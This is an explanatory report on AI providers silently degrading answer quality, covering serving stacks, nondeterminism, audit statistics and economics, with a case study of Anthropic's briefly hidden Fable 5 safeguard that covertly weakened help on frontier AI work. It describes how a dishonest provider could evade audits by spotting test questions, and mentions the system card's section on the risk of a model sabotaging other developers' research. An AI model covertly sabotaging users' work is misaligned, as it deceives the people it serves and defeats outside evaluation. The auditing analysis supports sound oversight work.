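# Different quality from the same AI model: why providers do it and whether users can tell

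## What determines the quality of the answer a user gets?

Large language models are programs that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in text. Most people who use one never run it themselves. They type into an app, or write a program that sends requests over the internet, and a company called the provider returns the answers. The provider may be the developer that trained the model, a host that runs another developer's model, or a reseller that passes requests on to another provider. The user chooses a model by name and receives text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the named model produced the answer.

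The model's name also doesn't determine how good the answer will be. The serving stack is everything between request and answer: filters, a router, hidden instructions, the model itself, and settings for how precisely and how long it computes. A provider can change any of these without changing the name, either for everyone or only for some customers, topics or hours of the day. A configuration is one particular setup of the stack around a given model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI developer Anthropic released in June 2026, are two configurations of the same underlying model.

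### One request, step by step

When a programmer sends a coding question to an endpoint, a provider's address for one named model, an input filter first checks it. The filter is usually a classifier trained to recognize certain topics. Fable 5's classifiers check for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, a request in the app that triggers a classifier goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and a notice names the model that answered. This handover is called a fallback. A program that calls the endpoint gets a refusal with a reason by default, but its developer can opt in to the fallback instead. Anthropic designed these steps to be visible, but a filter could also flag a request to later stages without telling the user.

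Next, software called a router decides which model or setting handles each request. It might send easy questions to a cheap model, or move traffic when one group of machines is full. The programmer sees only a few fields about this in the reply, which the provider's own software fills in. According to OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, the reply gives a model name and the service tier that handled the request, which may not be the tier the programmer asked for.

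The provider then places its own hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Even a short instruction can affect the quality of the answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on April 16, 2026. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Users could notice the shorter answers but could not see the instruction that caused them.

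The model itself starts running only at this point. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that were set during training. The "70B" in the name of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B means that it has about 70 billion weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful"). *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and how a formula turns those scores into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 97%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next.

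The crudest change at this stage is model substitution, in which the provider answers with a different or cheaper model than the one named, such as the 70-billion-weight Llama instead of the 405-billion-weight one. Two other methods keep the named model but change how it behaves. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. A law firm could train one on its old letters, and the provider would switch it on only for that firm's requests. Steering vectors are fixed lists of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations, the intermediate results it computes before the scores. If researchers have found the vector that goes with formal prose, adding it makes the answers more formal whatever the user asked for. Either method can make answers better or worse, and users can't tell from the reply alone that it was used.

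Providers choose a model's numerical precision mostly on cost. Quantization lowers precision by storing each weight with fewer digits, like rounding 4.173 to 4.2. The 405-billion-weight Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that quantization preserves much of a model's ability while slightly shifting its output probabilities. The user may notice a faster reply or no difference at all.

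Current models also work through a problem before they answer, and reasoning effort is how much computation they may use to do so. They do this work in extra tokens, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls reasoning tokens. OpenAI offers seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", though not on every model. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude models on Amazon's cloud always think first at the default level, "high", but skip thinking on simple tasks at "low". A programmer can choose a level and, at OpenAI, see how many reasoning tokens the answer used. Most people keep the default. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium in March 2026 and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. The company added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium until it reversed the change in April.

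Sampling is the step that picks a token from the probabilities. Its main control is temperature, a number that divides every score before the formula turns scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(score i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score j / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Users have been losing the ability to set the temperature. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a large reseller, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores.

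The last step is an output filter, which can block a finished answer or cut it short. OpenAI lets programmers request moderation of both the question and the answer, and returns the results with the reply. Users can easily notice a blocked answer, but if the filter instead caused the stack to write a second, milder answer, it would look like an ordinary one.

### Why two honest runs can differ

A model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nobody has changed anything. This is partly because of random sampling, but the answers still differ at temperature 0, which removes that randomness.

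In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracts the huge number, the 0.1 is lost. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally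 took 26.

The type and number of chips also affect the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In one run, the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups was about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition, but the competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by about 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit removed nearly all of the variation.

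Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Horace He disputes this. Running the same batch twice gives bit-for-bit identical results, he argues, so the variation must come from changes in the batch. If so, the variation depends on how busy the server is, and tests at noon and midnight may give different results even if the provider has done nothing wrong.

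### Four situations

Rounding noise isn't deliberate. When answers really have got worse, what a user can fairly complain about depends on what the provider did and disclosed.

| Situation | What the user can know at the time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A tier announced and labelled on each answer | The rule, and which model or setting produced this answer | The Fable 5 app hands a cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8 and shows a notice |
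| A rule announced in a document but invisible when applied | The rule in general, but not whether it affected this answer | Fable 5's original safeguard against work on rival frontier models |
| An undisclosed reduction | Nothing | A host advertises a full-precision Llama model and serves an 8-bit copy (an invented case) |
| An unintended fault | Nothing at first, and the provider may not know either | A routing error that hit Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 |

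The original Fable 5 safeguard was unusual because its rule was public but users could not tell when it applied. The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted its description, which said that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for requests about building frontier models. Instead, the safeguards would limit its effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and would "not be visible to the user". After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

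The routing error was one of three overlapping bugs. InfoQ (2025), citing Anthropic's analysis, reported that the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Anthropic wrote in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

Every row of the table except the labelled tier is a form of silent degradation, a reduction in quality that the user is not told about when it happens. The boundaries between rows are not sharp. Claude Code's lower default effort came with an explanation, but not with a label on every answer. Anthropic set the 100-word limit deliberately and did not disclose it, but did not expect it to make the code worse. Classifying such cases requires knowing what users were told and what the provider intended, and neither can be learned from the text of an answer.

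### The verification problem

A user who gets a disappointing answer cannot tell from that answer alone whether the provider weakened it. The user would need to compare it with the answer another configuration would have given to the same request, which the provider never generated. Asking again helps less than it seems to, because two answers can differ even when the provider weakened neither.

Auditors can get round this by comparing many answers instead of relying on one. Cai and colleagues state the task formally. The named model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x with probability P_spec(y|x), and the endpoint does so with probability P_actual(y|x). The null hypothesis, which the auditor assumes until the evidence counts against it, is that the two are equal for every prompt the auditor might send, meaning the provider is honest. The alternative is that they differ for at least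 some prompts. The test's false-positive rate is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it detects a dishonest one.

Suppose the named model solves 80% of a certain kind of mathematics problem and a cheaper substitute solves 60%. An auditor sends 20 problems and will accuse the provider if 12 or fewer answers are correct. An honest provider would score that low by chance about 3% of the time, which is the test's false-positive rate. A provider that always uses the substitute would score that low about 58% of the time, which is the test's power. Sending 100 problems and accusing the provider at 72 or fewer correct answers keeps the false-positive rate at about 3% and raises the power above 99%. But if the provider uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the larger test's power drops to about 10%.

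Even with plenty of questions, an auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate. The null hypothesis of no difference is strictly false for many honest providers, because different chips and batch sizes shift the probabilities slightly, and a sensitive enough test would flag them all. But a test that tolerates these small shifts may also miss mild quantization.

The other difficulty is obtaining P_spec, because an auditor needs a reference model, a trusted copy of the named model to compare against. Anyone with enough hardware can run one for models with published weights, such as Llama. For a model that only its developer holds, Bruckner suggests using the developer's own endpoint as the reference, which works for auditing a reseller but not for auditing the developer.

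## Why would a provider give some customers worse answers?

A provider that silently weakens some answers has decided both to weaken them and not to tell the customers who receive them. A good reason for weakening an answer often doesn't justify hiding it. For example, many companies deliberately sell a worse version of their own product, and most advertise the difference.

### Selling a weaker version openly

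In 1990 IBM introduced the LaserPrinter E, a cheaper laser printer that printed 5 pages a minute instead of the standard model's 10. PC Magazine discovered that the two were the same machine, except that IBM had added a few chips to the cheaper one to slow it down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) describes many cases in which manufacturers damage some of their products so that they can charge different customers different prices.

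Software makers do this too. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) reports that the student version of Mathematica, a mathematics program, once switched off the chip that speeds up decimal arithmetic. The student version cost a little over $100, and the professional version cost more than $500. Varian also quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit, who wrote that railway companies left the roofs off third-class carriages "to frighten the rich". Roofs would have cost very little, but passengers who could afford second class might then have travelled third.

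The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Suppose 100 professionals would each pay up to 100 a month for the full model and 40 for a weakened one, while 100 casual users would each pay up to 30 for the full model and 25 for the weakened one. Assume also that serving them costs nothing. If the provider offers only the full model at a single price, it can charge 100 and sell only to the professionals, which earns 10,000 a month. Or it can charge 30 and sell to everyone, which earns 6,000. It can't sell the full model to casual users at 30 and to professionals at 100, because the professionals would take the cheaper offer.

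Now the provider adds the weakened model at 25. It is worth 40 to a professional, who would gain 15 by buying it. To keep professionals on the full model, the provider must leave them at least that much gain, so it can charge them at most 85. It earns 8,500 from the professionals and 2,500 from the casual users, or 11,000 in total. The professionals pay 15 less than before for the full model, and the casual users, who previously bought nothing, get a model worth exactly what they pay. No one is worse off, which Deneckere and McAfee said was possible.

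It depends on several assumptions. The weakened version must be much less useful to the people who would pay most. In McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, v is what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) is what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c is the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price that the seller would charge for the full product alone. In the example c is zero, and the ratio is 83% for casual users but only 40% for professionals. If both groups valued the weakened model at half the full one, the provider could charge only 15 for it and 65 for the full model. It would earn 8,000, less than with one tier. By this reasoning, McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, doubts that Sony gained from selling 60-minute and 74-minute versions of the same recordable disc, since most people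 probably valued the discs roughly in proportion to their length.

A provider profits most by weakening the model in ways that matter to professionals but not to casual users. If the weakened model were worth 30 to both groups, the provider could charge 30 for it and 100 for the full model, earning 13,000. Professionals would then gain nothing from the second tier.

Varian's general rule is that versioning helps when it brings in customers who would otherwise not be served, and tends to do harm when it doesn't. If there were 400 casual users instead of 100, a provider with one tier would earn the most by charging everyone 30, for a total of 15,000, so casual users would already be served. Two tiers at 85 and 25 would earn it 18,500, but the professionals would lose 5,500 between them, and the casual users would get a worse model and be no better off overall. Total welfare would fall by 2,000.

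The seller also needs some market power, because if damaging the product saves nothing, competitors will sell the undamaged one at the same low price. And it must be unable to tell its customers apart. A provider that could recognize professionals would charge them 100 and casual users 30 for the same full model. An AI provider is unusual because it can read its customers' requests, whereas IBM could not see what its customers printed.

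Above all, buyers must be able to tell which tier they are getting. The professionals pay 85 because they believe they will receive the full model. An owner of the LaserPrinter E may not have known about the extra chips, but could measure how fast it printed.

### When buyers can't see the quality

Without that assumption, the provider can charge a professional 85 and deliver the weakened model. Once professionals expect this, they will pay no more than 40 for anything the provider offers. Its best option is then to sell to everyone at 25, which earns 5,000, less than half of what it earned with honest labels. A provider that wants to sell two tiers therefore has a strong interest in customers believing its labels.

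Distrust also hurts sellers who have done nothing wrong. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows this with used cars, which sellers know more about than buyers do. In the model, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value each car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to sell. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. At a lower price, the owners of the best remaining cars won't sell either. The average car on offer is then still worth less to buyers than its price, so no car sells at any price.

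Hosts that run the same published AI model could face a similar problem. Say the full-precision version costs a host 10 to serve and is worth 14 to customers, while a heavily compressed copy costs 6 and is worth 8. If half of the hosts are honest and customers can't tell which, they will pay about 11, and honest hosts survive. If only a quarter are honest, customers will pay 9.50, and every honest host loses money. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it destroys as well as what the cheated buyers lose.

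A car's owner eventually learns whether it is a lemon, but customers of some services may never learn how good the service was. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) named these services credence goods, and car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines them by what the expert knows and the customer doesn't, such as which repair a car needs. It distinguishes three ways experts can exploit this advantage, and each has a counterpart in AI.

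| Problem | At a garage | At an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A cheap repair that doesn't fix the car | A hard question goes to a weak model, which gets it wrong |
| Overtreatment | A new engine when an adjustment would do | An easy question gets thousands of tokens of costly reasoning |
| Overcharging | A bill for a part the mechanic never replaced | A cheap model answers correctly at the expensive model's price |

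Economists also use "credence goods" in a slightly different sense. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites work on goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. A programmer who pays for the 405-billion-weight Llama is like the buyer of organic food. Someone who lets a router choose the model is more like the driver at the garage, because they rely on the provider's judgment as well as its honesty.

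Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that either customers can verify which service they received or the expert is liable for a cheap repair that doesn't work. AI users usually lack both protections, because neither a reply nor a mistake in it shows which model ran.

### What cheating saves

A provider doesn't have to substitute every answer to save a lot of money. Suppose it sends 30% of requests to a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Compared with honest service, its serving cost is

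0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

which is a saving of 24%. If serving takes up 60 of every 100 in revenue and there are no other costs, profit rises from 40 to 54.40, or by more than a third.

Customers may notice very little. In the earlier mathematics example, the named model succeeds 80% of the time and the substitute 60%, so sending a random 30% of requests to the substitute lowers the average to 74%. A provider that sent only the easiest 30% could lower it by much less. The complaint would then be mostly about overcharging, because customers would be getting correct answers but not from the model they were billed for.

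In recent research on auditing, Bruckner assumes a provider that minimizes serving cost while avoiding detection, and describes three levels of effort. The simplest provider substitutes a cheaper model and ignores the possibility of a test. A more careful one recognizes published test questions and sends those to the real model. The most ambitious tries to imitate the real model's pattern of answers to any question, but Bruckner argues that doing this fully would amount to running the real model, which removes the saving.

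Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could also mix answers from the real model and a substitute at random, and use the real model more often when requests look like an audit. It could also limit the technical information customers receive. Several large providers removed or restricted a setting for adjusting the scores of individual tokens after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. An honest provider might do the same to protect its model, so such a restriction is weak evidence of cheating. These papers describe what a dishonest provider could do, but their assumptions are not evidence of how many providers do it.

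How customers pay affects which kind of cheating is tempting. Many endpoints charge by the token, and the provider counts the tokens. Longer answers and more reasoning bring in more revenue, which encourages overtreatment. If customers can't read the reasoning, they also can't check the count. For example, a provider that used 1,000 reasoning tokens could bill for 1,300. Even visible text leaves some room to overcount, because software can split "unhelpful" into two tokens or keep it as one. Charging by the token also doesn't discourage substitution if the provider can charge the advertised model's rate while running a cheaper model.

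A flat monthly fee creates the opposite incentive. Revenue stays the same however much the subscriber uses, so each extra token reduces profit, and the provider gains from shorter answers and less reasoning. Similarly, Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the fixed part of a taxi fare encourages drivers to serve many passengers instead of taking long routes.

In the opinion essay *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs*, Maier (2026) describes the lower default effort in Claude Code as a way to ration computation. Maier compares it to the light-bulb cartel of the 1920s, which limited bulbs to 1,000 hours. The limit involved a real engineering trade-off, but the sellers settled it without telling buyers. Maier also quotes an Anthropic employee as saying the company would test high effort as the default for business customers, and calls this product segmentation. The segmentation argument is plausible, but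 the comparison with a secret cartel is less so, because Anthropic announced the lower default in a dialog box and users could change it back.

### Motives other than profit per answer

Some providers weaken answers because they don't have enough computers to meet demand. A provider that can serve 1,000 full answers a minute and receives 1,200 requests could reject 200 of them or answer them all with a sixth less computation each. For most users, a slightly worse answer is better than none. Well-managed providers can have shortages too. McAfee's lecture notes show that even an efficient, competitive industry must sometimes run at full capacity, because that is when firms earn back the cost of building that capacity.

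A shortage of capacity is a poor argument for secrecy. If users knew that answers were weaker at busy hours, some would save their difficult work for the evening, which would relieve the shortage. By hiding the drop in quality, a provider mainly avoids complaints. Cai and colleagues accept that rerouting under heavy load may be well meant, but point out that it still breaks the implicit agreement with the customer and spoils research that depends on the named model.

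Providers have a better reason for secrecy when they want to withhold dangerous skills. If a model openly refuses to help with a biological weapon, the attacker learns that a filter flagged the request and can rephrase it until a version gets through. A vague or incomplete answer reveals much less, and the attacker may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

Secretly weakening answers to suspected attackers also harms innocent users. If 100 of a million biology requests come from attackers, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 95 requests from attackers and about 5,000 from innocent users. Around 98% of the weakened answers would therefore go to innocent users. They could appeal or look elsewhere if the provider openly refused, but a vaccine researcher who doesn't know about the filter might rely on a bad answer. Secrecy is easier to defend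 if the filter rarely makes mistakes and the weakened answer leaves information out without adding errors.

A similar argument applies to people who copy a model by training a cheaper one to imitate its answers, which developers call distillation. The copier sends a very large number of questions, any one of which can look ordinary. If the provider closes the account, the copier can open another, but if it quietly sends poor answers instead, the copier may spend money on training before discovering that the data is bad. However, a company that sends many questions to test a product can look much like a copier, and it could draw false conclusions from the answers it paid for.

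Providers might also want to slow down rivals that use their models to write code or plan experiments. A rival would switch to another model if it knew it was getting worse help, so the tactic works better in secret. The best argument for it is safety. Someone who believes that AI is advancing faster than anyone can control might see slowing it down as a public service, especially if the provider is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard covered requests about building frontier models, though Anthropic gave its own reasons for it.

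Slowing down rivals is the hardest motive to defend to the people affected. The provider charges rivals for help that it deliberately makes worse, and it profits if they fall behind. Outsiders can't tell whether it is acting out of concern for safety or commercial interest, because either motive would lead it to do the same thing. Openly refusing to serve rivals would slow them less, but it would leave them free to buy help elsewhere.

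### What holds providers back

Providers have a lot to lose if customers find out. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is about when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. In its model, no court enforces promises, but if a firm cheats one customer, all customers soon know and stop buying from it. The firm stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A firm whose price only just covers its costs has no such profits, so it will cheat. Customers may therefore have to pay somewhat more than cost to get what they were promised.

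Customers might not discover the substitution for a long time. Suppose two providers each charge 100 a month. One is a host that competes with dozens of others, spends 95 on serving and keeps 5. The other is a developer whose model nobody else sells, and it spends 40 and keeps 60. Substitution at the rate above would save the host 22.80 a month and the developer 9.60. If discovery would end all of a provider's business, and income is worth 1% less for each month it is delayed, the host would gain by cheating as long as the chance of discovery was below about 4.6% a month. The developer would gain only if the chance was below about 0.16%.

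The example suggests more reason to suspect cheap hosts than leading developers, but it leaves out some complications. If the developer's model is much better than the alternatives, many customers will complain but stay. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating firm can't return under a new name, which a small reseller might easily do. And they note that reputation deters cheating only if customers know which firm supplied them. When a reseller spreads requests across many hosts, a bad answer may hurt the reputation of the reseller or the model more than that of the host responsible.

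Competition lets dissatisfied customers leave and makes it harder to sell an openly damaged product at a profit, but it also reduces the margins that make honesty worthwhile. Dulleck and colleagues tested these effects in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers posted prices for a low-quality and a high-quality service, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which one they needed. The seller then learned what the buyer needed and chose what to provide. They compared all 16 combinations of four market features: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition.

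Competition in the experiment lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often provided too little quality when they had no liability, meaning no obligation to provide a service good enough for the buyer's needs. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Liability brought the clear improvement, while verifiability helped only slightly, although the theory had predicted that it would be enough by itself. Real providers face more pressure than these sellers did, because AI customers can compare experiences online and journalists can investigate, whereas buyers in the experiment knew only their own history with a seller. But the results give reason to doubt that competition alone would stop providers from cutting quality that customers can't see.

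Staff can also expose a provider. If 50 people know about a hidden reduction in quality and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. With three people, it is about 3%. A large developer that trains special filters and measures their effects needs many people to know, while a small host can swap in a compressed model with one or two engineers. Employees must also realize there is something to reveal. An engineer who sends overflow traffic to a cheaper model may think of it as routine maintenance and not know that customers were promised anything else.

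## What did Anthropic hide in Claude Fable 5, and why did suspicion persist?

Anthropic itself disclosed the best-documented case of a provider hiding a reduction in quality, in the system card it published with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It abandoned the secrecy within two days. In November, after the release of Fable 5.2, users accused the company of secretly sabotaging their work. The evidence for that accusation is much weaker, but the events of June made many people willing to believe it.

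### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones.

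For all of these except frontier AI work, the safeguard was to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Users could also look up roughly how much performance they lost in the switch. According to the system card, Fable 5 solved 80% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Someone who saw the notice could accept the weaker answer, reword the request or go to another company.

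### How the hidden safeguard worked

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them under its own name, but less effectively than it could and without telling the user. The card's examples of such work were pretraining pipelines, which feed a new model its text during the first and longest stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that training over many chips; and the design of AI chips.

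The card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. If an engineer asked why a training run on 2,000 chips kept stalling, the provider could add a hidden instruction to give only general advice. It could also use a steering vector to push the model's activations away from detailed technical reasoning, or switch on a small add-on trained to answer such questions as a less expert model would. In each case, the engineer would receive a fluent answer from Fable 5 and might spend days following it.

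Anthropic's phrase "limit effectiveness" could mean that the weakened answers would only omit useful information, or that they would also contain mistakes, which could ruin an expensive training run.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune reported, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) adds that this traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still be large. If 0.1% of organizations were affected and each sent an average amount of traffic, they would send 0.1% of all traffic, and the safeguard would weaken 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, it would weaken 3%. Companies that build AI models are probably heavy users, so the lower figure is more realistic, but the weakened requests would be among those they cared about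 most.

### Why Anthropic wanted a hidden safeguard

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it was concerned about the pace of AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original passage, which linked the safeguard to AI systems that could accelerate their own development. In the revised card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is unsure how severe this danger is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical safeguard would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

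The same card contains some evidence against the need for such a measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. The best argument for keeping the model from rivals anyway is that a model can save their engineers a lot of time without replacing any of them, and that a developer who waits for proof of a dramatic acceleration may act too late.

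Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and can therefore be narrower. As with dangerous skills, an open refusal encourages people to keep rephrasing. If one rewording in ten gets past the filter, someone who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, and will know when it does. Widening the filter to cover neighboring topics makes this harder, but also catches more innocent requests. With a hidden filter, people who try 20 rewordings get 20 plausible answers and can't easily tell which came from the model at full strength, so the provider can keep the filter close to the requests it wants to stop.

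The argument is sound but incomplete, because it covers the number of mistakes and not the harm each one does. Suppose that out of a million ordinary requests, a narrow hidden filter wrongly weakens the answers to 100 and a wide visible one wrongly flags 1,000. If users lose ten minutes switching to another model after each visible mistake, the total is about 167 hours. If they lose an eight-hour working day to bad advice after each hidden mistake, the total is 800 hours, almost five times as much from a tenth as many mistakes. The hidden filter would do less harm overall only if its average mistake wasted less than 100 minutes.

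Users also report mistakes they can see, which helps the provider correct its filter. They mostly don't report hidden ones, because a poor answer gives them no reason to suspect a filter.

Publishing the policy weakened the case for hiding the safeguard, because the people with the most reason to evade it would be the best prepared for it. A rival laboratory that read the card could send its most important questions to another company's model and compare the answers, while a graduate student who had never heard of the card would be much less likely to check.

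### What critics objected to

Most of the anger was about the secrecy. According to Fortune, critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Fable 5's other safeguards met this expectation, which made the hidden one harder to defend. Anthropic told users when it flagged a question even in biology, where the possible harms include weapons. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, said hidden weakening causes problems for outside evaluators.

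Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

That conclusion is too strong. If a second laboratory used the leading model to build a better one, the frontier would advance. Howard's rule would then apply to the new leader, and each later overtaking would advance the frontier again. The rule would stop a leader from using its model to pull further ahead, but it would also help less careful developers catch up, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared. The disagreement is partly about whether one company far ahead is more dangerous than many companies close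 behind it.

Howard's proposal exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position. A company worried about the overall pace of AI development could limit its own use of the model as well as its rivals'. Limiting only its rivals also gives it a commercial advantage. The card doesn't dispel the suspicion of a commercial motive, since Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of the section on the first version. In a later essay on the dispute, the programmer Drew Breunig suggests that Anthropic may be acting both from fear of AI and to hold back competitors.

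### The reversal

On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison (2026), it apologized and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff". On June 11, Anthropic replaced its description of the safeguard in the system card.

Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but not for the restriction. The reasons in the revised card are almost the same as those in the original, and Fable 5 still did not answer flagged requests about frontier development itself. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

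After the change, Anthropic treated these requests like the others that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. App users got a labelled answer from Opus 4.8, and programs got a refusal with a reason unless their developers had opted in to falling back to Opus 4.8. The reason came in a fixed format, so developers could also write code to retry the request elsewhere. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback was automatic and developers could not turn it off, but the software recorded each use of it. Developers can use these records to count the answers from the weaker model, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done under the original policy.

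Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would make mistakes. It wrote that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and would improve precision later. Coverage is the share of forbidden requests that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are forbidden. If a filter flags 200 requests and only 40 are about frontier development, its precision is 20%, and the other 160 requests go to a weaker model by mistake.

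Fable 5's safeguards could interrupt ordinary-looking work. When Anthropic tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, 20.9% of its attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The safeguards therefore seem to have removed most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test, although differences of a few points on 89 tasks may be partly chance. Some of the tasks may also have involved security work that the classifiers were meant to catch. The result covers all of the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how precise the one for frontier development is.

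Anthropic also removed a footnote from the section of the card that assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers while pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. The footnote concerned how well-behaved the model was while the first version of the safeguard was running, and Anthropic deleted it as no longer relevant. The question had belonged in that section because a model that a company deliberately weakens for its rivals could look, from the outside, much like a model that sabotages them of its own accord.

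### What the first version did to the model

Section 7.6 of the card, in the part on model welfare, gives a little more detail about the hidden safeguard. In that part, Anthropic considers whether Claude might have experiences or preferences that deserve moral concern. The section describes the safeguard's first version as involving "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning that Anthropic altered how the model worked while it was answering.

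Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a problem it had seen in an earlier model, in which the model switches back and forth between answers. It then monitored for distress with outside markers and with probes, which detect particular patterns in a model's activations. It reported that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard.

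Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic wrote that it had resolved the central ones by launch. According to the card, Mythos 5 prefers the later version of the safeguards, which forwards requests to a weaker model, but still expresses some concerns about that version.

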